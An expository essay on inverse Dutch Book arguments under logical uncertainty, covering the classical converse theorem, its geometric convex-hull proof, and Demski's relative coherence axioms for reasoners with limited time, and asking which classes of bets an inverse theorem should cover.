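# Inverse Dutch Book Arguments for Logical Uncertainty

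## Bets on sentences and reasoning without full logical knowledge

A Dutch Book is a package of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers use Dutch Books to argue about which degrees of belief are rational. The ordinary Dutch Book argument shows how to construct such a package against an agent who breaks a rule of probability. An inverse Dutch Book argument shows that no such package exists against an agent who follows a given set of rules. Philosophers usually call the theorem behind it the converse Dutch Book theorem. Both arguments are well understood for an ideal reasoner who knows every logical relation among the sentences it bets on. They are much less clear for a reasoner who has had time to work out only some of those relations and is therefore unsure about mathematics and logic as well as empirical facts.

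The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces these arguments to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", which mentions the threat of a losing book only in passing. Bruno de Finetti later identified degrees of belief with betting rates and called a set of them coherent if and only if nobody can build a Dutch Book from it.

### Prices, payoffs and a losing package

Suppose a unit bet on rain pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Someone who believes to degree 0.8 that it will rain should be glad to buy this bet for £0.70, since the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.70 = £0.10. The expected gain is zero at a price of £0.80 and negative above that. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes how to reverse this reasoning and measure a belief by the highest price the person would pay for the bet. On this "betting interpretation", an agent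 believes a sentence A to degree x if it would buy the unit bet on A for up to £x and would also sell it for £x.

Write P(A) for that price. The agent posts prices, and a bookie then decides which bets to make at those prices, and how large. If the bookie picks a stake r for the bet on A, the agent pays rP(A) and receives r if A is true. Let V(A) be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. The agent's net payoff is then

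r(V(A) − P(A)).

With P(A) = 0.7 and a stake of r = 10, the agent wins 3 if A is true and loses 7 if A is false. If the stake is negative, the agent sells the bet. With r = −10, it receives 7 at the start and pays 10 if A turns out true. The same formula therefore covers buying and selling, and the payoff of a package is the sum of the payoffs for each sentence in it.

This is an idealisation, since real people turn bets down and don't value money in exact proportion to its amount. The formula also assumes that somebody eventually settles the bet. The setup matches what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a "forced betting situation", in which the agent must post prices and an opponent dictates the stakes and direction of each bet. The purpose of the setup is to expose faults in a set of prices.

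The probability axioms for sentences are three conditions on P:

1. 0 ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 for every sentence A.
2. If A is a tautology, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B), where A ∨ B is the sentence "A or B".

A sentence A and its negation ¬A cannot both be true, and "A or ¬A" is a tautology, so the axioms imply that P(A) + P(¬A) = 1. Suppose an agent posts a price of 0.6 for a bet on A and 0.5 for a bet on ¬A. The bookie sells the agent one unit of each bet.

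| | Bet on A | Bet on ¬A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.1 |
| A false | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −0.1 |

The agent has paid 1.1 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1, so it loses 0.1. Had the prices summed to 0.9, the bookie would have bought both tickets and the agent would again have lost 0.1. Each bet alone looked fair to the agent, and the loss comes only from combining them.

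Additivity, the condition on A ∨ B, has a similar defence. Let P(A) = P(B) = 0.3 and P(A ∨ B) = 0.5, where A and B are incompatible. The bookie sells the agent a unit bet on A and another on B, and buys from it a unit bet on A ∨ B. The agent pays 0.6 and receives 0.5 at the start. If one of the two sentences is true, it then collects 1 and pays out 1; if neither is true, no more money changes hands. Either way, it loses 0.1. But this works only because A and B are incompatible. If both were true, the agent would collect 2, pay out 1 and finish 0.9 ahead. A bookie who doesn't know whether A and B are compatible therefore cannot tell whether the package is a Dutch Book.

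### Why the axioms require logical omniscience

In textbook examples with coins and dice everyone can see which sentences are incompatible. Mathematics is different. Leonard Savage, one of the architects of the modern theory of personal probability, raised the difficulty in a passage that Hacking quotes at the start of a 1967 paper. Someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit in order to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. (Hacking's answer was to count as possible every world that the person has not yet ruled out.)

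Let D0, D1, and so on up to D9 be the ten sentences that give the digit of π at decimal place 10³⁰ as 0, 1, and so on up to 9. Somebody who has not computed the digit would sensibly post a price of about 0.1 on each sentence. But one of the sentences is provable in arithmetic and the other nine are refutable, so an agent whose prices respect everything that follows from arithmetic must post 1 on the right digit and 0 on the rest. The person who posts 0.1 has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already accepts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists logical uncertainty among the open problems for agents that are smaller than the world they reason about, and describes it as the problem of combining logic with probability.

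The requirement to have no logical uncertainty is called logical omniscience. As Pettigrew (2020) explains in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, a logically omniscient agent is certain of every logical truth, equally confident in logically equivalent sentences, and never more confident in a sentence than in its consequences. The last condition follows from the probability axioms. If A implies B, then A and ¬B are incompatible, so P(A) + P(¬B) = P(A ∨ ¬B) ≤ 1. Since P(¬B) = 1 − P(B), it follows that P(A) ≤ P(B). The derivation holds whether or not anyone has noticed that A implies B.

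How much omniscience the axioms require depends on what "tautology" and "cannot both be true" mean. On the narrowest reading, a tautology is a truth of propositional logic, which a truth table can check, so the axioms don't cover the digits of π. Even this requirement is demanding, since a formula with 50 sentence letters has a truth table of about 10¹⁵ rows. On wider readings, the axioms cover all logical truths, or everything provable from some background theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any computation that halts, so an agent coherent in this sense must be certain of all those outputs in advance. They wanted to model how an agent estimates what a computationally demanding program will return, but this agent has no use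 for such estimates.

It is hard to see this standard as a measure of good reasoning. Pettigrew considers a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and has to determine the status of Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is a tautology. The student is surely not irrational to be less than certain of it at first, or to grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a point about betting. When an agent must post a price on a sentence that it knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, any price strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees a Dutch Book, whereas a blind guess of 0 or 1 might be right and avoid one. Applied to π, the standard ranks an agent who posts 1 on D7 on a whim, and has some chance of passing, above an agent who honestly estimates 0.1 for every digit and is certain to fail.

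If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no computable price function gives 1 to all its theorems and 0 to every sentence it refutes, however fast the computer. Given such a function, a program could estimate the price of any sentence to within 0.1, then output "yes" if the estimate was above one half and "no" otherwise. It would output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. Gödel's diagonal technique supplies a sentence G that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "the program outputs 'no' on G". The program always halts, so Peano arithmetic can prove what it outputs on G. If the output is "no", G is a theorem, and the output should have been "yes". If the output is "yes", Peano arithmetic refutes G, and the output should have been "no". Both cases are contradictory, so the price function cannot exist.

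Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, put this result in context by comparing two requirements on prices. If every truth of arithmetic, provable or not, must have price 1, then no formula of arithmetic can define the prices. If prices have to respect only what is provable, a formula can define them, but no program can compute them. So the wide reading of the axioms sets a standard that no actual agent can meet, however long it thinks.

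### Demski's model of a reasoner with limited time

One response is to require coherence only in the long run. A program can revise its prices as it proves more theorems, so that the price of each sentence converges and the limiting prices are coherent. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that its limiting prices are coherent by checking three conditions due to Haim Gaifman, relative to a background theory Γ. A sentence that Γ proves has price 1, a sentence that Γ refutes has price 0, and if Γ proves that two sentences are not both true, the price of their disjunction is the sum of their prices. But agents bet before prices converge, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that convergence in the limit gives only weak guarantees about the earlier prices.

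Abram Demski took up the finite-time case in a forum post, *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments*. The list of links beneath *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a post from a related series, dates it to 7 February 2016. The usual justification for approximating a coherent limit is that the approximation will always be open to some Dutch Book, but any particular weakness will disappear in time. Demski found this unclear, and asked what a Dutch Book argument can establish about an agent's prices at a single moment, given what the agent has proved by then.

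His model gives the agent a theorem prover, a computable function con(Γ, n), where Γ is now a finite set of sentences rather than the background theory, and n is a time limit. The function searches for a contradiction in Γ and returns 1 if it finds one by time n, and 0 otherwise. Despite the function's name, an output of 1 means that Γ is inconsistent. An output of 0 does not prove that Γ is consistent, because a longer search may still find a contradiction.

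An agent that has been running for time t works in two stages. It first runs con on various sets for various lengths of time and records the results in S, with entries such as con(Γ, n) = 0 and con(Γ, n) = 1. Demski calls S the agent's logical knowledge and uses "constraints" for the entries that record a contradiction. A separate procedure then turns S into prices, written P_S(A). Demski admits that this two-stage design is a large assumption, though not an unusual one for the algorithms he had in mind. It lets one give the pricing procedure an invented S and see what prices the agent would have posted if its searches had gone differently.

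For the digit at place 10³⁰, a short search would show that D3 and D7 contradict each other, because one decimal place cannot hold two digits. So S soon contains an entry like con({D3, D7}, 100) = 1. A search for a contradiction in ¬D7 would run for a very long time without finding one, so S would contain con({¬D7}, 1000000) = 0.

What should prices look like, given S? Demski's proposal is to keep the classical axioms but let them apply only where S contains the relevant constraint. He calls the result relative coherence:

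1. 0 ≤ P_S(A) ≤ 1.
2. If con({¬A}, n) = 1 is in S, then P_S(A) = 1.
3. If con({A, B}, n) = 1 is in S, then P_S(A) + P_S(B) = P_S(A ∨ B).

These axioms can be called "pair axioms" because they constrain only one or two sentences at a time. In the π example, they require the agent to price D3 ∨ D7 at the sum of its prices for D3 and D7, which is 0.2 if each is priced at 0.1. They do not fix the price of D7 itself until a search refutes ¬D7, when it must become 1. Savage's bettor can satisfy the axioms without computing the digit.

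Prices of 0.6 on A and 0.5 on ¬A, which classically allow a Dutch Book, violate nothing here until S contains two constraints. The first is that {A, ¬A} is contradictory, so P_S(A) + P_S(¬A) must equal P_S(A ∨ ¬A). The second is that the negation of A ∨ ¬A is contradictory, so P_S(A ∨ ¬A) must equal 1.

The ordinary Dutch Book argument carries over to these axioms with little change. If S shows that ¬A is contradictory and the agent still prices A at 0.9, a bookie who has read S buys the bet for 0.9 and expects to collect 1. If S shows that A and B cannot both be true and the agent prices A, B and A ∨ B at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, the bookie can use the earlier package of bets again, provided both parties assume that a bet on A ∨ B pays exactly when A or B is true. Demski suggests picturing either a bookie who is as ignorant of logic as the agent, or an agent that protects itself against any bookie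 as well as its ignorance allows.

He acknowledges that for some conceivable records no prices satisfy the axioms, for instance if S reported a contradiction in A alone and another in ¬A alone. He expects that a real proof system would never produce such a record, but he gives no general account of when suitable prices exist.

Demski's other doubt is that the axioms feel like "a poor fit" for the information they draw on. The search can find contradictions in sets of any finite size. For example, let N be an enormous number defined by a short program. The search can quickly find that "N is divisible by 2", "N is divisible by 3" and "N is not divisible by 6" are contradictory together, while having found no contradiction between any two of them. That discovery goes into S as a constraint, but none of the pair axioms covers constraints on three sentences.

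Even if the three axioms seem to fit poorly, that doesn't show that a bookie can exploit an agent who keeps them. The ordinary Dutch Book argument shows only that an agent who breaks the axioms is exploitable, not that one who keeps them is safe. Showing that an agent is safe requires an inverse argument, which Demski expects to be harder because it has to specify exactly which bets the bookie may use and then show that no combination of them is a Dutch Book. He asks readers whether the three axioms are sufficient for an inverse Dutch Book argument and, if not, how one might reformulate them.

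## What an inverse argument must prove, and the classical proof

Demski's question has a well-understood model in the classical case, where a short proof shows that a logically omniscient agent who obeys the probability axioms is safe from every Dutch Book. That proof has a different quantifier structure from the proofs in the previous section.

Suppose the agent posts prices P(A₁), …, P(Aₙ) on n sentences. Let W be the set of worlds that count as possible, and let V_w(A) be the truth value of A in world w, 1 or 0. The agent's payoff in world w from a package with stakes r₁, …, rₙ is

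G(w) = r₁(V_w(A₁) − P(A₁)) + … + rₙ(V_w(Aₙ) − P(Aₙ)).

The package is a Dutch Book if G(w) < 0 for every w in W. The two theorems are then:

- **Ordinary:** for every P that violates an axiom, *there is* a package such that G(w) < 0 in *every* world w in W.
- **Inverse:** for every P that satisfies all the axioms, and for *every* package, *there is* a world w in W with G(w) ≥ 0.

The inverse of "if X, then Y" is "if not X, then not Y", and its converse is "if Y, then X". The inverse and converse are logically equivalent, so Demski's "inverse" and the philosophers' "converse" refer to equivalent claims.

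The ordinary theorem needs only one recipe for a losing package per axiom. The inverse theorem must cover infinitely many packages, including ones that place uneven stakes on hundreds of sentences. Armendt (1993) notes in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* that the bookie's freedom to choose large stakes only magnifies small losses in the ordinary argument, but the converse argument needs that freedom. A proof that covered only unit stakes would leave open whether some other mixture of stakes could beat the agent.

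The world in which the agent avoids a loss can differ from package to package, and it must if the agent posts any price strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a single world w gave G(w) ≥ 0 for every package. Reversing all the stakes in a package changes its payoff to −G(w), which would also have to be at least 0. So G(w) would be 0 for every package, which happens only if each price equals the truth value of its sentence in w, which is either 0 or 1.

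### The ordinary proof for additivity

Let A and B be incompatible, with prices P(A) = a, P(B) = b and P(A ∨ B) = c. At most one of A and B is true in any world in W, so V_w(A ∨ B) = V_w(A) + V_w(B) throughout W. The bookie puts a stake of s on A, s on B and −s on A ∨ B. The agent's payoff is

s(V_w(A) − a) + s(V_w(B) − b) − s(V_w(A ∨ B) − c) = s(c − a − b).

The truth values cancel, so the payoff is the same in every world. If c is less than a + b, the bookie chooses s = 1, and if c is greater, the bookie chooses s = −1. Either way, the agent loses |a + b − c|. The earlier example with prices 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 is the case s = 1, with a loss of 0.1.

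*A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (Negri, 2018) derives the same axiom without starting from incompatible sentences. For any A and B, V_w(A ∨ B) + V_w(A ∧ B) = V_w(A) + V_w(B), where A ∧ B is the sentence "A and B". Four bets with stakes of 1 and −1 then force the prices to obey the same equation. If A and B are incompatible, a single bet forces the price of A ∧ B to be 0, and additivity follows.

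If the agent keeps additivity, so that c = a + b, the payoff of this package is 0 in every world. The proof establishes nothing else about such an agent, because it doesn't cover packages with unequal stakes on the same three sentences or packages that include other sentences.

Such an agent can still be made to lose money for certain. Suppose it posts a price of 0 on every sentence. Its prices lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy additivity, since 0 + 0 = 0. But a bookie can buy a bet on a tautology from it for nothing and collect 1. The ordinary proof for additivity is correct, but satisfying additivity doesn't protect this agent because it violates the axiom about tautologies.

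An ordinary argument can treat the axioms one at a time, but an inverse argument must treat them all together. Alan Hájek makes a general version of this point in his handbook chapter *Dutch Book Arguments* (not the encyclopedia entry of the same title). Philosophers have offered Dutch Book arguments for many norms besides the probability axioms, and a converse theorem for any one of them must assume that the agent obeys all the others. Hájek wonders how anyone could state that assumption precisely. It can be stated precisely once the list of axioms and the class of bets are fixed, which is one reason to fix both before attempting a proof.

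### Why the case for the axioms needs the inverse theorem

The ordinary theorem is not enough to recommend the axioms, because it doesn't rule out that people who keep them are also open to a sure loss. Hájek calls this a "gaping loophole". He compares the reasoning to a warning that if you violate some rule, you will eventually die. The warning is true, but it is no reason to follow the rule, because those who follow it will die too.

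For example, if W contains only the world in which every digit of π has its actual value, an agent that posts a price of 0.1 on each candidate for a digit is exploitable, whether or not its prices are additive. The ordinary proof of additivity still holds, but adopting additive prices makes the agent no safer unless it also gets the digit right.

Hájek thinks the converse premise should ideally be universal: if you obey the rule, you are not susceptible. He adds that a weaker premise may do, namely that if you obey the rule, *possibly* you are not susceptible. If every violator is exploitable and at least some of those who comply are safe, there is apparently an incentive to comply. This is a fair point about incentives, but the weaker premise is easy to satisfy. Additivity alone satisfies it because some agents with additive prices are safe, even though an agent who prices everything at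 0 also has additive prices and is exploitable. Demski asks whether a list of axioms is *sufficient*, and answering that requires the universal premise.

### Kemeny, Lehman and the proof by expectation

The demand for safety against every package predates the work usually credited with the theorem. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*, quotes de Finetti's 1931 definition of coherence, which already covers every choice of stakes on any set of the events a person has considered. De Finetti then derived the laws of probability from this definition. Hájek reports that Ramsey also seems to have known that obeying the laws prevents a losing book, though no proof by Ramsey survives.

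Hájek credits the converse theorem to two independent papers from 1955. Both arose from Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which studied how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap had adopted the probability axioms, and critics complained that nothing justified them. Kemeny (1955), in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, set out to justify the axioms by showing that they are necessary and sufficient for betting rates to be fair. Lehman (1955), in *On confirmation and rational betting*, looked for necessary and sufficient conditions for a book not to be "dutch", a term Lehman took from professional bookmakers. Lehman acknowledged that de Finetti's work already contained essentially the same results as the paper's Theorem 1.

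In modern form the proof is short. As Howson (1993), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, remarks, it is enough to consider expectations.

Suppose the agent's sentences are all those that can be built from finitely many basic sentences using "not", "and" and "or", and let W contain every assignment of truth values to the basic sentences. Each world w has a description D_w, a conjunction that lists which basic sentences are true in w and which are false. With two basic sentences A and B, the four descriptions are A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬B, ¬A ∧ B and ¬A ∧ ¬B. Let P satisfy the axioms, and let each world w have weight q_w = P(D_w).

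1. The weights are at least 0 and sum to 1, because the descriptions are pairwise incompatible and their disjunction is a tautology.
2. Every sentence A is equivalent to the disjunction of the descriptions of the worlds where it is true. So P(A) is the sum of the weights of those worlds, which is the weighted average of V_w(A).
3. The weighted average of V_w(A) − P(A) is therefore 0 for every sentence A. Multiplying by stakes and adding up bets doesn't change this, so the weighted average of G(w) is 0 for every package.
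4. If G(w) were negative in every world, its weighted average would be negative. So G(w) ≥ 0 in at least one world, and the package is not a Dutch Book.

(Equivalent sentences have equal prices because each implies the other, and under the axioms no sentence costs more than its consequences.)

The proof covers infinitely many packages in four lines because step 3 doesn't depend on the stakes. But steps 1 and 2 assume that the prices respect every logical incompatibility among the descriptions and every equivalence between a sentence and a disjunction of descriptions, whether or not anyone has noticed them.

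Consider prices of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on ¬A, with an arbitrary stake r on A and an arbitrary stake s on ¬A.

| | Bet on A | Bet on ¬A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.4r | −0.4s | 0.4(r − s) |
| A false | −0.6r | 0.6s | −0.6(r − s) |

If r is larger than s, the agent gains when A is true and loses when it is false. The reverse holds if r is smaller, and if the stakes are equal, the agent breaks even either way. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two rows, the average is 0.24(r − s) − 0.24(r − s) = 0, so no choice of r and s makes both totals negative.

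The proof does not cover the exploitable prices of 0.6 and 0.5 from the previous section, because step 3 requires a single set of weights that makes all the bets fair at once. The bet on A, at a price of 0.6, is fair if the world where A is true has weight 0.6. The bet on ¬A, at a price of 0.5, is fair only if the world where A is true has weight 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even in a Dutch Book each single bet has an expected value of zero when calculated from the agent's own price for it. These zero expected values don't block the loss as they did in the proof, because each is calculated with different weights.

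*The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) draws a parallel with finance, where an arbitrage opportunity is a set of trades that yields a profit without risk. A coherent bookmaker in de Finetti's sense values every combination of bets at its expected payoff under one probability. Financial theory likewise rules out arbitrage by finding a probability under which each asset's price equals its expected payoff.

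The proof assumes that the agent prices every combination of its basic sentences. If it prices only a few sentences, checking the axioms on those few isn't enough. Suppose the agent prices A at 0.3 and A ∧ B at 0.5, and prices nothing else. Neither sentence is a tautology, the two are compatible, and there is no price on a disjunction, so these prices violate none of the three axioms. But the bookie can sell the agent a unit bet on A ∧ B for 0.5 and buy one on A for 0.3. The agent is down 0.2 at the start, and whenever it collects on A ∧ B it must also pay out on A, so it loses at least 0.2.

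A partial list of prices avoids a sure loss exactly when the prices extend to a probability on all the combinations. *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (2021) states de Finetti's theorem in this form. Prices of 0.3 for A and 0.5 for A ∧ B have no such extension, since every probability assigns A at least as much as A ∧ B.

### The geometric version

We can test a partial list directly, without first pricing the missing sentences. Treat the n prices as a point p in n-dimensional space, and each world as the point whose coordinates are the truth values of the n sentences in that world. Each world is a corner of a cube with sides of length 1. The stakes form a vector r, and the payoff in world w is r · (w − p), where the dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.

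The convex hull of W is the set of all weighted averages of the points in W, with weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1. The theorem is:

**For any non-empty finite set W of worlds, no Dutch Book exists against prices p exactly when p lies in the convex hull of W.**

If p is in the hull, then p is a weighted average of the worlds. For any stakes r, the same weighted average of the payoff r · (w − p) is r · (p − p) = 0, so the payoff cannot be negative in every world. This is the expectation proof, except that the weights come from the hull instead of the axioms.

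If p is outside the hull, the bookie needs stakes that lose the agent money in every world. To construct them, let p* be the point of the hull nearest to p, and let r = p − p*.

1. For every world w, r · (w − p*) ≤ 0. If this number were positive, a short step from p* towards w would stay inside the hull and come closer to p, but p* is already the nearest point.
2. The payoff in w is r · (w − p) = r · (w − p*) − r · (p − p*). The last term is r · r, the squared distance from p to p*.
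3. So the payoff is at most −(r · r), which is negative in every world. The stakes r make a Dutch Book.

The plane through p* at right angles to r separates p from all the worlds and is called a separating hyperplane. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) traces the geometric condition to de Finetti's later work, from 1974. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a blog post, presents both directions of the proof with pictures and takes the bookie's stakes to be the difference between p and a point in the hull. The nearest point in the hull always works, but some other points don't. The post also states its inverse theorem for packages that never gain and sometimes lose. That version is too strong when some world has weight 0, but the version for sure losses holds in general.

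With one bet on A and one on ¬A, the two worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their hull is the line segment between them, where the prices sum to 1. The point (0.6, 0.4) is on this segment. For the point (0.6, 0.5), which is off the segment, the nearest point on it is (0.55, 0.45). The recipe then gives stakes of 0.05 on each sentence and a loss of 0.005 in both worlds. Multiplying the stakes by 20 gives the package of unit bets from the previous section, which loses 0.1.

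For an inverse argument, the theorem replaces a search through all packages with a search for one set of weights. Mundici's version makes this explicit using Gordan's theorem, a result about systems of linear inequalities. The numbers V_w(Aᵢ) − P(Aᵢ) form a table with one row for each world and one column for each sentence. By Gordan's theorem, there are either stakes for the columns that make the total in every row negative or weights for the rows that make the weighted average of every column zero, but not both. Such stakes prove that the agent is exploitable, while such weights prove that it is safe, and anyone who has the weights can check the proof with arithmetic.

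The geometric proof works for any non-empty finite set W of 0/1 points, so W need not be exactly the set of assignments that classical logic allows. Jeff Paris used this generality to extend the Dutch Book theorem to several non-classical logics. With n sentences, W has at most 2ⁿ points, so it is finite even if it represents infinitely many worlds. For infinitely many sentences, *Betting on Quantum Objects* (2017) cites a theorem of Kühr and Mundici that replaces the hull with its closure, which adds the hull's limit points.

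Changing W changes which prices are safe. For two sentences A and B with prices a and b, we can write each world as a pair of truth values.

| Worlds in W | Prices with no Dutch Book |
|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | a and b both between 0 and 1 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | a and b at least 0, and a + b ≤ 1 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | a and b at least 0, and a + b = 1 |
| (1, 0) | a = 1 and b = 0 |

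Prices of 0.7 and 0.6 are safe when all four worlds count. If the world where both sentences are true is removed, a bookie can sell the agent both bets for 1.3, and the agent will collect at most 1. Removing worlds can only shrink the hull, so an agent who is safe relative to a small set of worlds is also safe relative to any larger set that includes it. The last row repeats the π example, where only perfect knowledge is safe. Which row applies to an agent with incomplete logical knowledge depends on which worlds ought to count for it, and the theorem does not determine that.

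### Packages that guarantee a gain

Hájek has also raised a difficulty that remains even when both theorems are proved. If a package of bets at the agent's prices loses in every world, reversing all the stakes gives a package at the same prices that gains in every world. An agent who prices A at 0.6 and ¬A at 0.5 could sell both bets for a total of 1.1 and pay out exactly 1, for a certain profit of 0.1.

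So there is a parallel argument for the opposite conclusion. If you violate the axioms, some package of bets that you consider fair guarantees you a gain. If you keep them, no such package exists, because reversing it would produce a Dutch Book. Both statements are true and have the same logical form as the ordinary and inverse theorems. A defender of the Dutch Book argument therefore has to explain why the possibility of a sure loss should count against violating the axioms if the possibility of a sure gain doesn't count in favour.

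The original argument relied only on the existence of a losing package. Replying that a bookie out for profit would never offer the gainful package would make the case for the axioms depend on the bookie's motives. Hájek instead changes which bets count. An agent willing to pay 0.6 for a bet will also buy it for 0.5, so he includes every bet that the agent finds fair *or favourable*, not only bets at exactly the posted price.

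The ordinary theorem still holds after this change, because fair bets are still included. The inverse theorem also holds. If the agent's prices form a probability function, each fair or favourable bet has an expected payoff of at least 0. So does any package of these bets, which means the package cannot lose in every world.

The parallel theorem about gains is false, though. Suppose somebody offers to buy a bet on A for 0.6 and a bet on ¬A for 0.5. An agent with prices of 0.6 and 0.4 satisfies the axioms, finds the first offer fair and the second favourable, and accepts both. It receives 1.1 and pays out 1, making the same certain profit of 0.1 as the agent who violates the axioms. So an agent that satisfies the axioms can still make sure gains, although it is protected from sure losses.

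## Choosing which bets the bookie may use

An inverse theorem covers every package of bets in some class, so it is harder to prove for a larger class and trivial for a small enough one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a correct version has to restrict the form and number of the bets. Kemeny and Lehman, for instance, allowed only finitely many. Anyone who uses the theorem to recommend the axioms must explain why safety from that particular class of bets matters.

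The restrictions that matter here concern the size of a package, what counts as a loss, whether the agent buys and sells at the same price, and what happens to a bet that nobody ever settles. The same prices can pass under one choice and fail under another. (What the bookie knows is a separate question.)

### Single bets or packages

Suppose the bookie may make only one bet with the agent. The payoff r(V(A) − P(A)) is negative in every world only if the price of A is below 0 or above 1, or if A has the same truth value in every allowed world and the price differs from it. The agent from the first section who prices A at 0.6 and ¬A at 0.5 is therefore safe, and so is one who prices both at 0.9. Additivity relates the prices of several sentences, so no single bet can test it.

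Any fixed limit on package size lets some exploitable prices pass. Suppose the agent prices each of the ten sentences D0 to D9 about the distant digit of π at 0.09. The bookie can buy all ten bets for 0.9 and collect 1, but no package that uses only nine of the sentences is a Dutch Book. At most one of the nine is true, so the hull contains all non-negative prices that sum to at most 1, and the nine prices sum to 0.81. With a hundred exclusive and exhaustive sentences at 0.009 each, the bookie needs all hundred bets. The same construction works against any limit, so an inverse argument should allow packages of every finite size.

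Adding up the payoffs in a package relies on what Hájek calls the package principle, that a collection of bets is worth the sum of its bets' separate values. People often have good reason to break it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either of two bets but not on both. Hájek adds a case in which placing one bet affects another. He is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so a bet on Labour makes the bet on her mood worse. Excluding packages with such interference would make the ordinary theorem fail for an agent who violates additivity only where bets interfere.

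The forced betting setup avoids the problem by stipulating that the agent values the payoffs linearly and must honour every bet. This does little to weaken an inverse argument, because an agent that is safe when it has to accept every package at its prices is still safe when it may refuse some.

### Finite or infinite packages

Suppose an agent has a proof that a certain program halts but no idea how long it will run. Let Hₙ be the sentence "the program halts at step n". Exactly one of these sentences is true, and the agent, seeing no reason to favour any step, gives them all the same price. That price must be 0. If it were 0.001, for example, the bookie could sell the agent 1,001 of the bets for a total of 1.001, and the agent would collect at most 1.

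If bets on each Hₙ are priced at 0, no finite package of them guarantees the bookie a profit, because in a world where the program halts after all the steps the package covers, the bets cost nothing and pay nothing. But a bookie who may buy a bet on every Hₙ at once pays nothing and is certain to collect 1.

These prices violate countable additivity. If a sentence is true exactly when one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive sentences is true, countable additivity requires its price to equal the sum of their prices. "The program halts" has a price of 1, but the prices of the Hₙ sum to 0. Hájek credits Ernest Adams (1962) with the Dutch Book theorem for countable additivity.

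De Finetti and Savage both denied that rational beliefs have to satisfy this condition. One reason for doubt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the condition forbids spreading belief evenly over an infinite list even when nothing favours one item over another. The entry also notes that the loss is purely theoretical, since nobody can make and settle infinitely many bets.

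Hájek reports another objection, from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She suffers no penalty for taking finitely many, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden, which she wants above all to avoid. Each piece is worth taking when considered separately, even though taking them all is a disaster. The three philosophers conclude that someone can reasonably judge every bet in an infinite package favourable and the whole package unfavourable, so vulnerability to an infinite Dutch Book need not be irrational.

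Countable additivity also doesn't make an agent safe from all infinite packages. Suppose the agent prices heads at 0.5 on every toss of a fair coin, and W leaves out only the world in which every toss lands tails. For each n, the bookie buys a bet on heads at toss n with a stake of 2ⁿ, to be called off if an earlier toss landed heads. Unless the bet is called off, the agent loses 2ⁿ⁻¹ on heads and gains the same amount on tails. If the first head comes at toss n, the agent has already gained 1 + 2 + … + 2ⁿ⁻² = 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 and now loses 2ⁿ⁻¹, so it finishes 1 down whichever world in W is actual. The bookie is using the old gambling strategy of doubling the stake after every loss. An inverse theorem for infinite packages would therefore have to limit the stakes as well.

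None of this has to be a problem for an agent with a finite record S of logical knowledge. Any actual bookie stops after finitely many bets, so the natural class to allow is packages containing any finite number of bets.

### Certain loss, or possible loss with no possible gain

A Dutch Book is a set of bets that loses money in every allowed world. Hájek calls a set of bets a "semi-Dutch Book" if it at best breaks even and loses money in at least one possible outcome. He traces the argument based on it to Abner Shimony in 1955.

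Suppose the search has not refuted D7, but the agent prices it at 0. The bookie buys a unit bet on D7 for nothing. The agent loses 1 if the digit is 7 and breaks even otherwise. The agent has taken a risk with no possible gain, although this isn't a Dutch Book because it may not lose anything.

Prices that allow no semi-Dutch Book are strictly coherent. When W is finite, prices are strictly coherent exactly when some set of weights reproduces them and gives *every* allowed world a weight above 0. As in the expectation proof, the weighted average of the payoff is 0, but because every weight is now positive, a package that loses in one allowed world must gain in another. For two exclusive sentences that may both be false, prices of 0.3 and 0.7 are coherent but not strictly coherent. The bookie can sell the agent both bets for a total of 1, and the agent gets its money back if one sentence is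 true and loses it all if both are false.

Strict coherence seems a reasonable demand on a reasoner with limited time, who shouldn't treat a sentence as impossible before anyone has refuted it. But Demski's pair axioms don't guarantee strict coherence, since they allow a price of 0 on a sentence that the search has failed to refute. If semi-Dutch Books count, a single bet is enough to show that the answer to his question is no.

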